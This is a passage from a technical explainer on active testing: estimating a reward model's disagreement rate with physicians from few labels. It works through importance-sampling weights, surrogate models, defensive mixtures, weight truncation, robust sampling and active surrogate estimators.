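- The 9,000 easy pairs have a rate of 0.2% and the 1,000 hard pairs have 66.2%. The ratio is 0.16, so 32 labels are enough.

An auditor can estimate the ratio before paying for any labels by putting predicted probabilities into the formula, but overconfident predictions will make the saving look larger than it is.

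The formula applies to the unbiased weighted estimator. Sawade's normalised estimator, with its own optimal rule, would need about 125 labels in the original worked pool. Fixing the number of easy and hard pairs in advance, instead of leaving it to chance, does slightly better than either. The best allocation gives each group a share proportional to its size times √(p(1 − p)), and would need about 98 labels here. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* approximates this allocation for language models.

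### Where the scores come from

Auditors don't know the true probabilities, so they estimate them with a surrogate model that predicts the label an expert would give. π(y) denotes the probability that the surrogate assigns to label y. Combining these probabilities with the audited model's output gives a predicted loss for every item in the pool. Kossen and colleagues derived the expected-loss scores in the table below for three common losses. Squaring each loss before averaging gives the scores for the root-mean-square rule.

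| Loss | Expected-loss score | Root-mean-square score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (f − μ)² + σ² | √((f − μ)⁴ + 6(f − μ)²σ² + 3σ⁴) |
| Cross-entropy | −Σ_y π(y) log f(y) | √(Σ_y π(y) (log f(y))²) |
| Error rate (1 minus accuracy) | 1 − π(y*) | √(1 − π(y*)) |

For squared error, f is the audited model's numerical prediction, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the surrogate's prediction, assumed to be normally distributed in the right-hand column. The score is high when the two models' predictions differ or when the surrogate is uncertain for any reason, including disagreement among experts. For cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the correct label, f(y) is the probability the audited model assigns to y. For the error rate, y* is the label to which the audited model assigns the highest probability. With a reward model, y* is the answer it rates higher,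 so the score is the square root of the surrogate's probability that the physician will prefer the other answer.

The choice of rule can do the most damage with cross-entropy, a loss developers often use for Bradley–Terry reward models. Suppose that in the worked pool the reward model gives its preferred answer 98% on easy pairs and 50% on hard ones, and that these probabilities are exactly right. The expected loss is 0.098 on an easy pair and 0.69 on a hard one, so the expected-loss rule makes hard pairs seven times as likely to be sampled. But an easy pair's loss is usually 0.02 and occasionally 3.9, which gives a root mean square of 0.55. The better rule, which uses the root mean square, makes hard pairs only 1.25 times as likely to be sampled. In this example, sampling by expected loss has 44% more variance than uniform sampling, and even the best rule improves on uniform sampling by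 less than 1%. To save labels, the auditor would need a surrogate that can predict which easy pairs the reward model is likely to get wrong.

### Finding confident mistakes

The audited model is unsuitable as its own surrogate because its confident mistakes would get low scores, however large their losses turn out to be once an expert labels them. Using it this way sets π equal to f. For squared error, the difference between the two predictions is then always zero. For cross-entropy, the score reduces to the model's predictive entropy, which measures how evenly its probabilities are spread over the possible labels. For the error rate, the score becomes 1 minus the model's confidence in its top answer. Such overconfidence caused the failure that Sawade and colleagues saw with naïve Bayes.

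A separate surrogate model can raise the score considerably just by being less sure of an answer than the reward model is. If the reward model is 99.9% confident in answer A, its own predictive entropy is 0.008. If the surrogate gives A only 60%, the expected cross-entropy is 2.8, about 350 times as high. For the error rate, the square-root score rises from 0.03 to 0.63, a factor of 20.

Finding these mistakes helps more than refining the predictions on pairs that already look doubtful. Suppose a surrogate flags 1,000 of the 9,000 easy pairs in the original worked pool, and these include 150 of the 180 disagreements among the easy pairs. The attainable ratio then falls from 0.55 to 0.32, and the auditor needs 65 labels instead of 109. A surrogate that predicted the outcome of every hard pair correctly, but was no better on the easy ones, would reduce the ratio only to 0.42.

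*Active Surrogate Estimators* recommends a surrogate whose errors are as unrelated as possible to those of the audited model. Kossen and colleagues describe several ways to get one:

- An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Where the audited model is confidently wrong, some members usually disagree with it, so the average is less certain.
- A model from a different family tends to make different mistakes. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can expose errors that a neural network would repeat.
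- Retraining on the test labels as they arrive gives the surrogate information the audited model never had. Each retraining also varies the predictions a little, so over a whole audit the successive versions act like an ensemble.
- The surrogate can be larger and slower than the audited model, because it only has to run during the audit.

### The image experiments

Kossen and colleagues tested these ideas in 2021 on image classifiers, most of them much smaller than current models. In the first set of experiments, they trained each classifier on only 250 images to make prediction difficult. The procedure then labelled up to 1,000 images from a pool of 5,000 others to estimate the classifier's cross-entropy. The team repeated the audit 1,085 times on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 872 times on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

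On MNIST, the audited model was a Bayesian neural network, which represents its uncertainty with a probability distribution over its weights. Choosing items by the network's predictive entropy worked better than uniform sampling, and choosing them with a Bayesian surrogate retrained 12 times during the audit worked better still. Using a random forest also beat uniform sampling, but it did not beat using the network's entropy.

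On Fashion-MNIST, the audited model was a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Sampling images by its predictive entropy did worse than sampling uniformly. The paper suggests this is because an ordinary network's predictions poorly reflect the gaps in what it has learned. Sampling guided by a second ResNet, retrained as labels came in, beat uniform sampling. An ensemble of ResNets did better still, although it was trained only once, on the original 250 images, and used no test labels. The random forest did best, seemingly because it made different mistakes. It took the least computation to train and was not necessarily more accurate.

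The larger experiments used classifiers trained on full-sized datasets. Their accuracy was 93 to 94% on Fashion-MNIST, 92 to 93% on CIFAR-10 (photographs in 10 classes) and 78 to 80% on CIFAR-100. Each audit drew from a pool of 1,000 test images, and the team repeated it with 1,000 random pools. The surrogates were ensembles of 5 to 10 networks, trained once and never updated. These audits produced the fourfold saving in labels on the simpler datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the twofold saving on CIFAR-100.

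For some CIFAR-100 images, a ResNet-18's predictive entropy was several orders of magnitude lower than its true loss. The ensemble avoided most of these underestimates, but its predictions were noisier on images where the loss was small. On CIFAR-10, increasing either the number of ensemble members or their size helped, but the number seemed to matter more. Five ResNet-18s were a better surrogate than one ResNet-50, a much deeper network. The paper recommends using the audited model as its own surrogate only as a last resort.

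### Why accuracy estimates improved anyway

Kossen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on CIFAR-10 and found a similar saving. They sampled in proportion to 1 − π(y*), the rule that should do no better than uniform sampling. Several details of the experiment can explain the gain.

The procedure used a probability floor, which kept every image's score at or above 0.2 times the uniform probability. The floor brings the distribution closer to the square-root rule when most of the predicted error probabilities are tiny. In the variant of the worked pool with disagreement rates of 0.2% and 66.2%, sampling by p alone takes 200 labels to match 200 uniform ones. Adding the floor makes the easy pairs about six times as likely to be drawn and reduces the number to 43, not far from the optimal 32.

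The size of the pool also matters. A pool of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images contains only 70 to 80 errors. Sampling by p without replacement removes the most likely errors early, which leaves less loss to estimate from later draws, whereas uniform sampling leaves the mix of images unchanged. The advantage grows with the fraction of the pool that is labeled, and would be small for 200 labels from a pool of 10,000.

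The error measure may also have made the rule look better than it is. The main results are medians of the squared error, which give no weight to rare failures. In the same variant of the worked pool, without a floor, about 99 audits in 100 would find no disagreement among the easy pairs, and their estimates would cluster around 6.6%, with a standard error of only 0.35 points. In the remaining audit, a single easy disagreement would add 17 points to the estimate. The mean squared error would equal that of uniform sampling, but the median would be less than a tenth as large. The paper's appendix repeats the main comparisons using the average logarithm of the squared error, with the same conclusions, but logarithms also reduce the influence of rare large errors. The floor limits such jumps in the actual experiments, which do not show how much each of these factors contributed.

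More recent results are consistent with the idea that the expected-loss rule suits some losses better than others. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues ran LURE with this rule and 500 labels, repeating each audit 1,000 times. On a regression dataset with squared error, where the rule is close to optimal, the median squared error was nearly 30 times smaller than with uniform sampling. On CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, it was almost twice as large as with uniform sampling. Uniform sampling also did better on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, another image dataset. They attribute the poor image results to a surrogate that tracked the true losses poorly. The rule may also contribute, because with cross-entropy it can do worse than uniform sampling even when the surrogate's probabilities are exactly right. An auditor estimating an error rate can avoid this second problem by taking the square root of the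 predicted error probability.

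## When a probability becomes tiny: the variance blow-up and its remedies

The variance of the weighted estimate depends on the sum of ℓ_i²/q_i, and one error with a tiny selection probability q_i can contribute more to that sum than all the other items together. These probabilities are smallest where the surrogate is most confident that the audited model is right, so the variance can blow up when the surrogate is confident but wrong.

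### Basu's elephants

The classic warning is the circus example in Basu (1971). A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of his 50 elephants by weighing only one. He plans to weigh Sambo, who was of average weight three years ago, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this is not random sampling, so they agree to select Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900. The draw picks Sambo. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate divides his weight by 99/100, so the estimate for the whole herd is barely more than the weight of one elephant. If the draw had picked Jumbo, the biggest, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

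The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but no single estimate is useful. In 99 draws out of 100 the estimate is about 50 times too low, and in the remaining one it is about 100 times too high.

### One hundred overlooked errors

Something similar can happen in the worked pool. Physicians disagree with the reward model on 180 easy pairs, but suppose the surrogate is wrongly certain that they agree on 100 of them. Each of those 100 pairs then has a probability of one in a million per draw, compared with one in 10,000 under uniform sampling. All the other pairs follow the square-root rule, so a hard pair is five times as likely to be drawn as an easy one. The auditor draws 200 pairs with replacement.

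Each overlooked error has a weight of 1/(10,000 × 0.000001) = 100. If the auditor draws one, it adds 100/200, or 50 percentage points, to the estimate. The chance of drawing any of the 100 errors is one in 10,000 per draw, so about 98% of audits include none of them. Their estimates leave out 100 of the 680 disagreements and centre near 5.8% instead of 6.8%. The other 2% of audits give an error rate of around 56%. These rare jumps keep the estimate unbiased, because 2% of 50 points is the missing 1 point.

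The overlooked errors contribute (1/N²) × 100/0.000001 = 1 to the variance of a single draw, and everything else contributes about 0.02. The total is about 16 times the variance under uniform sampling, which is 0.063, so the standard error with 200 labels is 7.1 points instead of 1.8. About 12 uniformly sampled labels would give the same variance as these 200. If the auditor had forecast the variance from the surrogate's predictions, the forecast would have been 46% below the variance under uniform sampling.

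The expected-loss rule would do far more damage. The square-root rule gives a pair a probability of one in a million when its predicted disagreement rate is about four in a million. The expected-loss rule samples in proportion to that rate, without the square root, and would give the same pair a weight of about 17,500.

LURE offers no protection. Its weight for an overlooked error on the first draw is 98 instead of 100.

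### Why the labelled sample looks normal

In the 98% of audits that draw none of the overlooked errors, every weight is either 1.39 or 0.28. The estimates centre on 5.8% with a standard error of about 1.04 points, and calculating the standard error from the labelled sample gives roughly the same figure. A sound audit with the square-root rule has a standard error of 1.31 points, so the faulty audit appears more precise.

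Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, describe the same problem in simulations of rare events. The sample variance can look well behaved while the estimate is far too low, because the simulation has not drawn the cases with huge weights. They show that with too few draws, the estimate settles on the probability of a smaller event inside the one of interest. In the worked pool, the estimate reflects only the disagreements that the auditor has a realistic chance of drawing.

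More labels can make the result more misleading. With 2,000 draws, 82% of audits still find none of the overlooked errors. Their estimates still centre on 5.8%, but the standard error has fallen to 0.33 points, so the true value is now three standard errors away. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) examines the rule of stopping once the estimated variance falls below a chosen tolerance. It proves that this is likely to happen by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however badly the sampling distribution fits the problem. A small estimated variance is necessary for an accurate result but does not guarantee one.

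The median error over repeated audits also hides this failure. It is about 1.2 points for both the faulty audit and uniform sampling, although the faulty audit's mean squared error is 16 times as large. The mean reflects the rare jumps only if the experiment includes enough repetitions. A set of 50 audits has a 37% chance of containing no jumps.

### Effective sample size

A common check on weighted samples is the effective sample size,

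ESS = (Σ_m w_m)²/Σ_m w_m²

where w_m is the importance weight at draw m. It equals M when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to a 1992 technical report and estimate that thousands of publications have used it. The quantity it is meant to approximate is the number of ordinary, unweighted draws that would give the same variance. They show that the approximation rests on assumptions that rarely hold. It can never exceed M, although well-chosen weights make a sample worth more than M uniform draws. Nor does it depend on the losses, so it gives the same answer for an easy quantity and a nearly impossible one.

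Both faults show up in the worked pool. A sound audit with the square-root rule has an effective sample size of about 155, although its 200 labels are worth 367 uniform ones. The faulty audit also has an effective sample size of about 155 when it draws none of the overlooked errors, although its labels are worth only 12 uniform ones. If it draws one, the effective sample size drops to about 9, but by then the estimate has jumped by 50 points. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) rightly treats a low value as a symptom of trouble without taking a high one as proof that the method is working.

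Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, suggests also checking that the average weight is close to 1. In the faulty audit it is typically 0.99, with a standard error of 0.04, so the audit passes this check too. He notes that the problem "may be impossible to diagnose" from the observed weights, because the sample might contain nothing from the neglected region.

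An auditor can find the smallest probability, and therefore the largest possible weight, before buying any labels, because the pool is finite and the acquisition distribution assigns a probability to every item in it. An error on item i would add 1/(M N q_i) to the estimate. If that figure is 50 percentage points for any item, the auditor should change the distribution before drawing.

### Mixing in uniform sampling

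The most direct remedy is to draw uniformly some of the time. If q_i is the surrogate's probability for item i and ε is the share of uniform sampling, the new probability is

q_i' = (1 − ε) q_i + ε/N

No probability can now fall below ε/N, so no weight can exceed 1/ε. The sum that determines the variance is at most 1/ε times its value under uniform sampling, which gives

Var(R̂) ≤ (1/M) × [(1/ε) × (1/N) × Σ_i ℓ_i² − R²]

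Hesterberg calls this a defensive mixture. The same limit on the weights holds for LURE if the auditor mixes in uniform sampling over the remaining items at every draw. Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE converges to the true risk as the pool and the number of labels grow together. One condition of their proof is that every unlabelled item has a probability of at least β/N, for some fixed β above zero. A probability floor meets this condition, but a softmax alone does not guarantee one.

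The table shows the effect in the example pool. Variances are relative to uniform sampling with the same number of labels. The last column describes the original pool, where the surrogate misses nothing.

| Uniform share ε | Weight of an overlooked error | Audits that find at least one | Variance, 100 errors overlooked | Variance, sound surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2% | 16.1 | 0.55 |
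| 0.01 | 50 | 4% | 8.3 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 20% | 1.8 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 34% | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 64% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 87% | 1 | 1 |

With ε = 0.1, the variance falls from 16 times that of uniform sampling to 1.8 times, which is still worse than not using the surrogate. The variance equals that of uniform sampling when ε is just under 0.25. At ε = 0.5, the audit is 27% better than uniform sampling even though the surrogate has overlooked 100 errors. If the surrogate is sound, this protection adds little work. Matching the precision of 200 uniform labels takes 121 labels with ε = 0.5, compared with 109 for the unmixed rule. At 30 minutes a pair, the extra 12 labels take the physicians six hours.

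Hesterberg generally uses a share between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger values for harder problems or when one sample has to serve several purposes. In one example of the second case, he used 40 draws to estimate both the mean of a normal distribution and the probability of its 1% upper tail. Moving all the draws towards the tail cut the mean squared error for the tail probability to about a thirty-sixth of its value under simple sampling, but raised the error for the mean by a factor of more than 600. When he took a tenth of the draws from the original distribution, the error for the mean fell from 16.4 to 0.096, and the error for the tail probability rose by only 10%. An auditor runs the same risk by choosing pairs to measure disagreement and later reusing the labels to estimate something else, such as the rate of dangerous answers.

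For a fixed budget, setting the number of uniform draws in advance is slightly better than leaving it to chance. With 200 labels and ε = 0.1, the auditor makes exactly 20 uniform draws and 180 from the surrogate's distribution. The weights must still use the mixed probability q_i', whichever distribution produced the item. Weighting by the surrogate's own probability would bring back the weight of 100.

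Kossen and colleagues raised any score below 0.2 times the uniform probability to that floor. After rescaling, no weight can exceed 6. In the worked pool, the floor makes the variance 11% higher than under uniform sampling when the surrogate misses the 100 errors. When the surrogate is sound, the floor doesn't change the variance, because every pair is already above it. An auditor can also avoid item-level weights by sampling uniformly within groups, as in stratified allocation.

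### Recovering what the mixture loses

A defensive mixture limits how much worse than uniform sampling an audit can be, but gives up some of the benefit of a very good surrogate. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, describe a correction that Owen and Zhou introduced in 2000. It relies on a control variate, a quantity whose true average is known and whose sampling error therefore helps to correct the estimate. Here the quantity is N q_i − 1, where q_i is the surrogate's original probability. Its average over the pool is exactly zero, because the probabilities add up to 1. The corrected estimate is

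R̂ = (1/M) × Σ_m [L_m − β(N q_m − 1)]/(N q_m')

If a sample contains too many pairs to which the surrogate assigns a high sampling probability, the weighted average of N q_m − 1 is above zero, and the correction lowers the estimate. The auditor finds β by regressing the weighted losses on the weighted control variate. Estimating β from the same sample introduces a bias, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/M.

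With the best β, the variance is no higher than it would be with only the uniform share of the labels or only the surrogate's share, whichever is better. For ε = 0.5 and 200 labels, the estimate is at least as precise as one from 100 labels drawn from the better of the two distributions. The variance in the worked pool is much lower than this worst case. The correction reduces the relative variance from 0.73 to 0.68 when the surrogate overlooks the 100 errors, and from 0.60 to 0.50 when the surrogate is sound, which is below the unmixed square-root rule's 0.55. The auditor knows from the probabilities how much of the pool is hard, so chance variation in the number of hard pairs drawn no longer affects the estimate.

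The correction also makes the estimated error rate and the estimated accuracy add up to exactly 100%, so it no longer matters whether we count errors or correct answers. The plain weighted estimates generally do not add up to 100%.

He and Owen also consider choosing the mixture from a pilot sample. They recommend keeping every share above a minimum, because a very small share may produce too few draws to be useful. With two distributions, requiring at least 10% from each raises the variance by at most 12.5% over the best unrestricted mixture, if the auditor uses the control variates.

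### Truncating the weights

Another approach is to leave the draws unchanged and cap any weight above a chosen limit. In the worked pool, a cap of 10 means that an overlooked error adds 5 points to a 200-label estimate instead of 50, and the standard error falls from 7.1 points to 1.26. The cap also biases the estimate downward by 0.9 points, to an average of 5.9%, because the rare jumps are now too small to make up for the errors that most audits miss.

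With 200 labels this trade-off is reasonable, because the root mean squared error is 1.55 points, compared with 1.78 for uniform sampling. But the bias does not shrink as the auditor collects more labels, so at 2,000 labels the error is 0.98 points, compared with 0.56 for uniform sampling.

An auditor can calculate the largest possible bias before the audit. With losses of 0 or 1 and a cap of T, it is the sum of (1 − T/w_i) over the items whose weight w_i exceeds T, divided by N. In this example this maximum is 0.9 points, and the actual bias reaches it because all 100 affected pairs are errors. If the surrogate had been equally certain about 5,000 pairs, the maximum would be 45 points, which is too large to be useful.

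*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) adjusts the largest weights more gently. It fits a Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to those weights and replaces them with smoother values. In a test where the weights had infinite variance, the raw estimate still made big jumps after 100,000 draws, while the truncated and smoothed estimates were more stable. Neither method can help an audit that has drawn no large weight. In the worked pool, 98% of audits would still estimate about 5.8%, so mixing in uniform draws is the better remedy when the auditor can still choose the sample.

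### Normalising the weights

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by M also makes the jumps smaller, because an enormous weight then appears in both the numerator and the denominator. With normalised weights, drawing one overlooked error raises the estimate in the worked pool to about 37% instead of 56%. The variance falls from 16 times that of uniform sampling to about 6.5 times, but normalising introduces a bias of about 0.3 points. The estimate is still about 5.9% in audits that find none of the overlooked errors.

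Normalising the weights would have given the circus a much better estimate. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, recount that the statistician Hájek replied by proposing the use of auxiliary information about every item, such as the elephants' old weights. His estimate multiplies the herd's old total by the ratio of two weighted sums, one of the sampled elephants' current weights and one of their old weights. With a single elephant in the sample, the selection probability cancels, and the estimate is the old total multiplied by the ratio of that elephant's current weight to its old weight. This is sensible whether the draw picks Sambo or Jumbo. Datta and Polson list situations where normalised weights are the better choice, including when large values tend to have small selection probabilities, as the overlooked errors do.

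For a rare error, normalising the weights can make the estimate worse. In Hesterberg's example with all the draws moved towards the tail, the normalised estimate of the rare probability had a mean squared error about 60 times that of the unbiased one, and even simple sampling did better. The weights of the observations outside the tail dominated the denominator. With half the draws from the original distribution, the normalised estimate's mean squared error was only about a quarter higher than that of the unbiased one.

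Normalised weights also limit how much a good surrogate can reduce the variance. *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (2025) explains that the variance of the ordinary normalised estimator has a lower bound, even with an ideal sampling distribution. For a loss of 0 or 1, the bound is 4R(1 − R) times the variance of uniform sampling. In the worked pool, 4R(1 − R) is about 0.25, so the normalised estimator would need 51 labels to match 200 uniform ones, even if the surrogate predicted every physician's answer correctly. With the same surrogate, the unbiased estimator would need only one label.

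Auditors can also use an intermediate estimator, described by Datta and Polson, that divides by a blend of the known pool size and the size estimated from the weights. The data determine the blend, and in large samples this estimator has lower variance than either of the other two. It can still use only the labels that the auditor has drawn.

### Robust sampling

All the mixtures above require the auditor to choose ε. Li and colleagues instead use labelled data to estimate how much uniform sampling to mix in. They select each item for labelling independently, with probability π_i, and these probabilities add up to the label budget. Their estimator also uses a model's predictions of the labels. Its variance depends on the sampling probabilities as before, except that the squared error of the prediction replaces the squared loss.

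The method starts from a path between the active sampling rule, at ρ = 0, and the uniform one, at ρ = 1. The expected number of labels is the same at every point on the path. The linear path is the defensive mixture, with ρ in place of ε. The geometric path makes the probabilities proportional to π_i^(1−ρ), which brings the ratios between them closer to 1. If one item is 100 times as likely to be labelled as another at ρ = 0, it is 10 times as likely at ρ = 0.5. A third version, the Hellinger path, interpolates between the square roots of the probabilities.

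To choose a point on the path, the auditor estimates the expected squared error e_i² for every item, using historical data or an initial batch of labels. A search over values of ρ then finds the one that minimises the predicted variance, which comes down to minimising

Σ_i ê_i²/π_i(ρ)

where ê_i² is the estimate. Li and colleagues prove that if the chosen ρ converges to the best value as the dataset grows, the final estimate is approximately normal, with a variance no higher than that of either active or uniform sampling. This is a guarantee about large samples. To show that ρ does converge, they assume that the error estimates become accurate and that the sampling probabilities stay above a fixed minimum. The second assumption is itself a probability floor.

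The search cannot account for errors the surrogate misses when the same error estimates also determine the active probabilities. If π_i is proportional to ê_i, the predicted variance is always smallest at ρ = 0, which means no uniform sampling. If the surrogate missed 100 errors, the predicted variance would include no contribution from those pairs, and the search would still choose ρ = 0.

Li and colleagues therefore add a minimax step, which chooses the ρ with the best result under the worst plausible mistakes in the error estimates. The auditor sets a limit c on the total size of these mistakes, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, and minimises the largest variance they could cause. The worst case has a simple form:

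Σ_i ê_i²/π_i(ρ) + c × √(Σ_i 1/π_i(ρ)²)

The second term grows quickly when any probability is tiny. The larger c is, the closer the solution moves to uniform sampling.

Overlooking 100 certain errors in the worked pool corresponds to c ≈ √100 = 10. The minimax rule on the linear path then gives ρ ≈ 0.65 and a variance 28% below that of uniform sampling, which is almost exactly the largest reduction possible on that path.

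The geometric path would be a poor choice here. Halfway along it, an overlooked error still has a weight of 9.5, and the variance is almost twice that of uniform sampling. Even the best point on the path improves on uniform sampling by only 2%. The path puts no fixed floor under the probabilities, so a small enough starting probability can produce a huge weight at any ρ below 1. Li and colleagues still recommend the geometric path as the default, because it gave the best results of the three on their survey data. An auditor mainly worried about confident mistakes has good reason to prefer the linear path.

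Each experiment on robust sampling ran 500 trials, with intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time. One task was to estimate public approval of Joe Biden's political messaging from a Pew Research Center survey after the 2020 US election. When the predictive model was trained on little data, active sampling was less precise than uniform sampling, and its precision varied much more between trials. Robust sampling was more precise than both, and its intervals met the 90% target. In a version where the initial labels determined the active probabilities, active sampling became more precise than uniform sampling only as the initial batch grew. Robust sampling was never worse than either, and it moved away from uniform sampling as the error estimates improved. A second experiment, on the relationship between age and income in Californian census data, showed the same pattern.

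The text-annotation experiments are closer to an audit of a language model. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, labelled texts and stated its confidence in each label, and the active rule chose texts for human labelling with probability proportional to 1 minus that confidence. The experiments estimated the share of news articles with a right-leaning bias, the effect of hedging on whether a request seems polite, and the share of headlines that contain misinformation. Active sampling often gave wide intervals because the model was overconfident and some sampling probabilities were very small. Across the three tasks, robust sampling was essentially never worse than either alternative and sometimes much better than both.

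In a synthetic example, the pool has 7,000 items and the budget is 1,400 labels. The true errors average about 1 in the middle region and 2 elsewhere, but the estimates that guide sampling are 0.5 and 2.5, which exaggerates the difference. Active sampling is then only as accurate as uniform sampling with 1,213 labels, a loss of 13%. The robust version is as accurate as uniform sampling with 1,491 labels, a gain of 6.5%. Allowing for mistakes only in the middle region, where the estimates are too low, raises this to 1,495.

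The method still depends on c, which Li and colleagues choose by cross-validation on labelled data, and they acknowledge that a poor choice can leave the sampling too close to uniform or too far from it. Cross-validation can reveal an overlooked error only if the initial labels include one. In the worked pool, a uniform initial batch of 50 labels has about a 40% chance of containing any of the 100 overlooked errors. An auditor with a budget of 200 should therefore also keep a fixed share of uniform sampling, whatever value of ρ the initial labels suggest.

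## Predicting the missing labels: active surrogate estimators

In a weighted estimate each labelled item stands in for many unlabelled ones, so a single error with a tiny selection probability can ruin it. An alternative is to predict the missing labels. The auditor trains a surrogate on the labels collected so far, uses it to predict the loss on every item in the pool, and reports the average prediction. Kossen and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 and called it an active surrogate estimator, or ASE:

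R̂_ASE = (1/N) × Σ_i Σ_y π(y|x_i) × L(f(x_i), y)

Here π(y|x_i) is the probability the surrogate assigns to label y on item i, f(x_i) is the audited model's output, and L is the loss. When the loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, the inner sum is p̂_i, the surrogate's probability that the physician will disagree with the reward model. If the surrogate puts the probability of disagreement at 2% for every easy pair in the example pool and 50% for every hard one, the estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%.

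The formula contains no weights and no observed losses. Labels affect the estimate only by changing the surrogate, and even a labelled pair enters the average through its prediction. The error of the estimate is therefore

R̂_ASE − R = (1/N) × Σ_i (p̂_i − ℓ_i)

Predictions that are too high can cancel ones that are too low, so the surrogate can be wrong about many individual pairs as long as its average is right. Small errors on the easy pairs matter most because there are so many of them. If the surrogate gives 3% for easy pairs instead of 2%, the estimate rises to 7.7%.

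The surrogate predicts the expert's label, and the auditor calculates the loss from that prediction. Predicting the loss directly would waste information, because the auditor already has the audited model's outputs and the loss function. Predicting labels also lets the auditor reuse a surrogate that predicts physicians' choices for another reward model or another loss.

The full procedure is:

1. Train a first surrogate on whatever labelled data exist, such as the audited model's training set.
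2. Calculate a selection score for every unlabelled item.
3. Have an expert label the item with the highest score.
4. Add the label to the surrogate's training data and retrain it, either every time or after a batch of labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget of M labels runs out.
6. Average the final surrogate's predicted losses over the pool.

### What ASE avoids

One of Kossen and colleagues' three complaints about weighted estimators is that bad early weights persist. Suppose that on the tenth of 200 draws from the pool in the worked example, a poor early surrogate gives a hard pair only a tenth of the uniform probability. The auditor draws that pair anyway, and the physician disagrees with the reward model. LURE gives the pair a weight of 9.8, which adds 4.9 points to the final estimate. With the square-root rule and a sound surrogate, the same pair would have added about 0.15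 points. Later labels may correct the surrogate, but they cannot change the weight. In ASE, by contrast, each retraining revises the predictions for the whole pool.

Another complaint is that noisy labels enter a weighted estimate directly. If a physician clicks the wrong answer on an easy pair, that adds about 0.7 points under the square-root rule. ASE uses the same label as one training example among many, and an accurate surrogate can average out the noise. The difference matters less when a panel settles each label, as in the worked pool.

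Finally, weighting requires random selection with known probabilities. The surrogate learns from the selected labels, but the probabilities that keep the variance low may not favor the items that would improve the surrogate most, as the experiments below show. ASE doesn't need random selection, so it can always choose the item with the largest expected improvement.

### BALD and XWED

Kossen and colleagues adapted their selection rule for ASE from BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), a mutual-information score from active learning that counts only the uncertainty more data could remove. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derived BALD from the expected reduction in uncertainty about a model's parameters. They rewrote that quantity in terms of the predicted labels, which avoids refitting the model for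 every candidate item and every possible answer. They also applied BALD to preferences by treating each pair of options as a single input with two possible labels.

For a surrogate that is an ensemble of E models, let π_e(y) be member e's probability for label y and π(y) the average over members. Then

BALD = −Σ_y π(y) log π(y) + (1/E) × Σ_e Σ_y π_e(y) log π_e(y)

The first sum is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures uncertainty from every source. The second part subtracts the average entropy of the individual members. If every member gives 50% because physicians are divided, the two parts cancel. The score is high when the members are confident but contradict one another.

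BALD ignores the audited model, so it can spend labels on items that hardly affect the estimated risk. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) makes a related objection in ordinary active learning: reducing uncertainty about parameters need not improve the predictions that matter. XWED, the expected weighted disagreement, multiplies each term by the loss L(y) that the audited model would incur if the label were y:

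XWED = −Σ_y L(y) π(y) log π(y) + (1/E) × Σ_e Σ_y L(y) π_e(y) log π_e(y)

The first sum is now the total uncertainty about labels, with each label weighted by the loss if it were the true one. The second part subtracts the share of this uncertainty that each member would still have on its own.

The table shows an example with five pairs of answers, A and B, and an ensemble of two. The reward model scores A higher in every pair. Its cross-entropy loss on each pair is the negative natural log of the probability it gave to the physician's choice.

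| Pair | Members' probabilities for B | Reward model's probability for A | BALD | XWED, cross-entropy | XWED, loss of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10%, 90% | 60% | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 10%, 90% | 95% | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 10%, 50% | 95% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 50%, 90% | 95% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

On pair 3, the averaged prediction is 50% for each answer. Label B contributes −0.5 log 0.5 = 0.347 to the first sum of BALD, and the second part subtracts the members' average of 0.163, leaving 0.184. Label A contributes the same, so BALD is 0.37. XWED multiplies each label's 0.184 by the reward model's loss, which is 0.05 if the physician chooses A and 3.00 if the physician chooses B, so the score is 0.184 × (0.05 + 3.00) = 0.56. Pair 2 has the same BALD score but less than half the XWED score, because the reward model is less confident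 there and its loss if wrong is smaller.

Pairs 4 and 5 show a weakness in XWED. The members' probabilities are 40 points apart on both pairs, so both create equal uncertainty about the estimated risk. Yet XWED gives pair 4 more than twice the score of pair 5, because logarithms magnify disagreement about an unlikely label. With a loss of 0 or 1, counting correct answers instead of errors would reverse their order, although the ASE estimates of accuracy and error rate always add up to 100%. Kossen and colleagues tested XWED only with cross-entropy, so its value for estimating an error rate is unproven.

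### Evaluating a classifier that had never seen a seven

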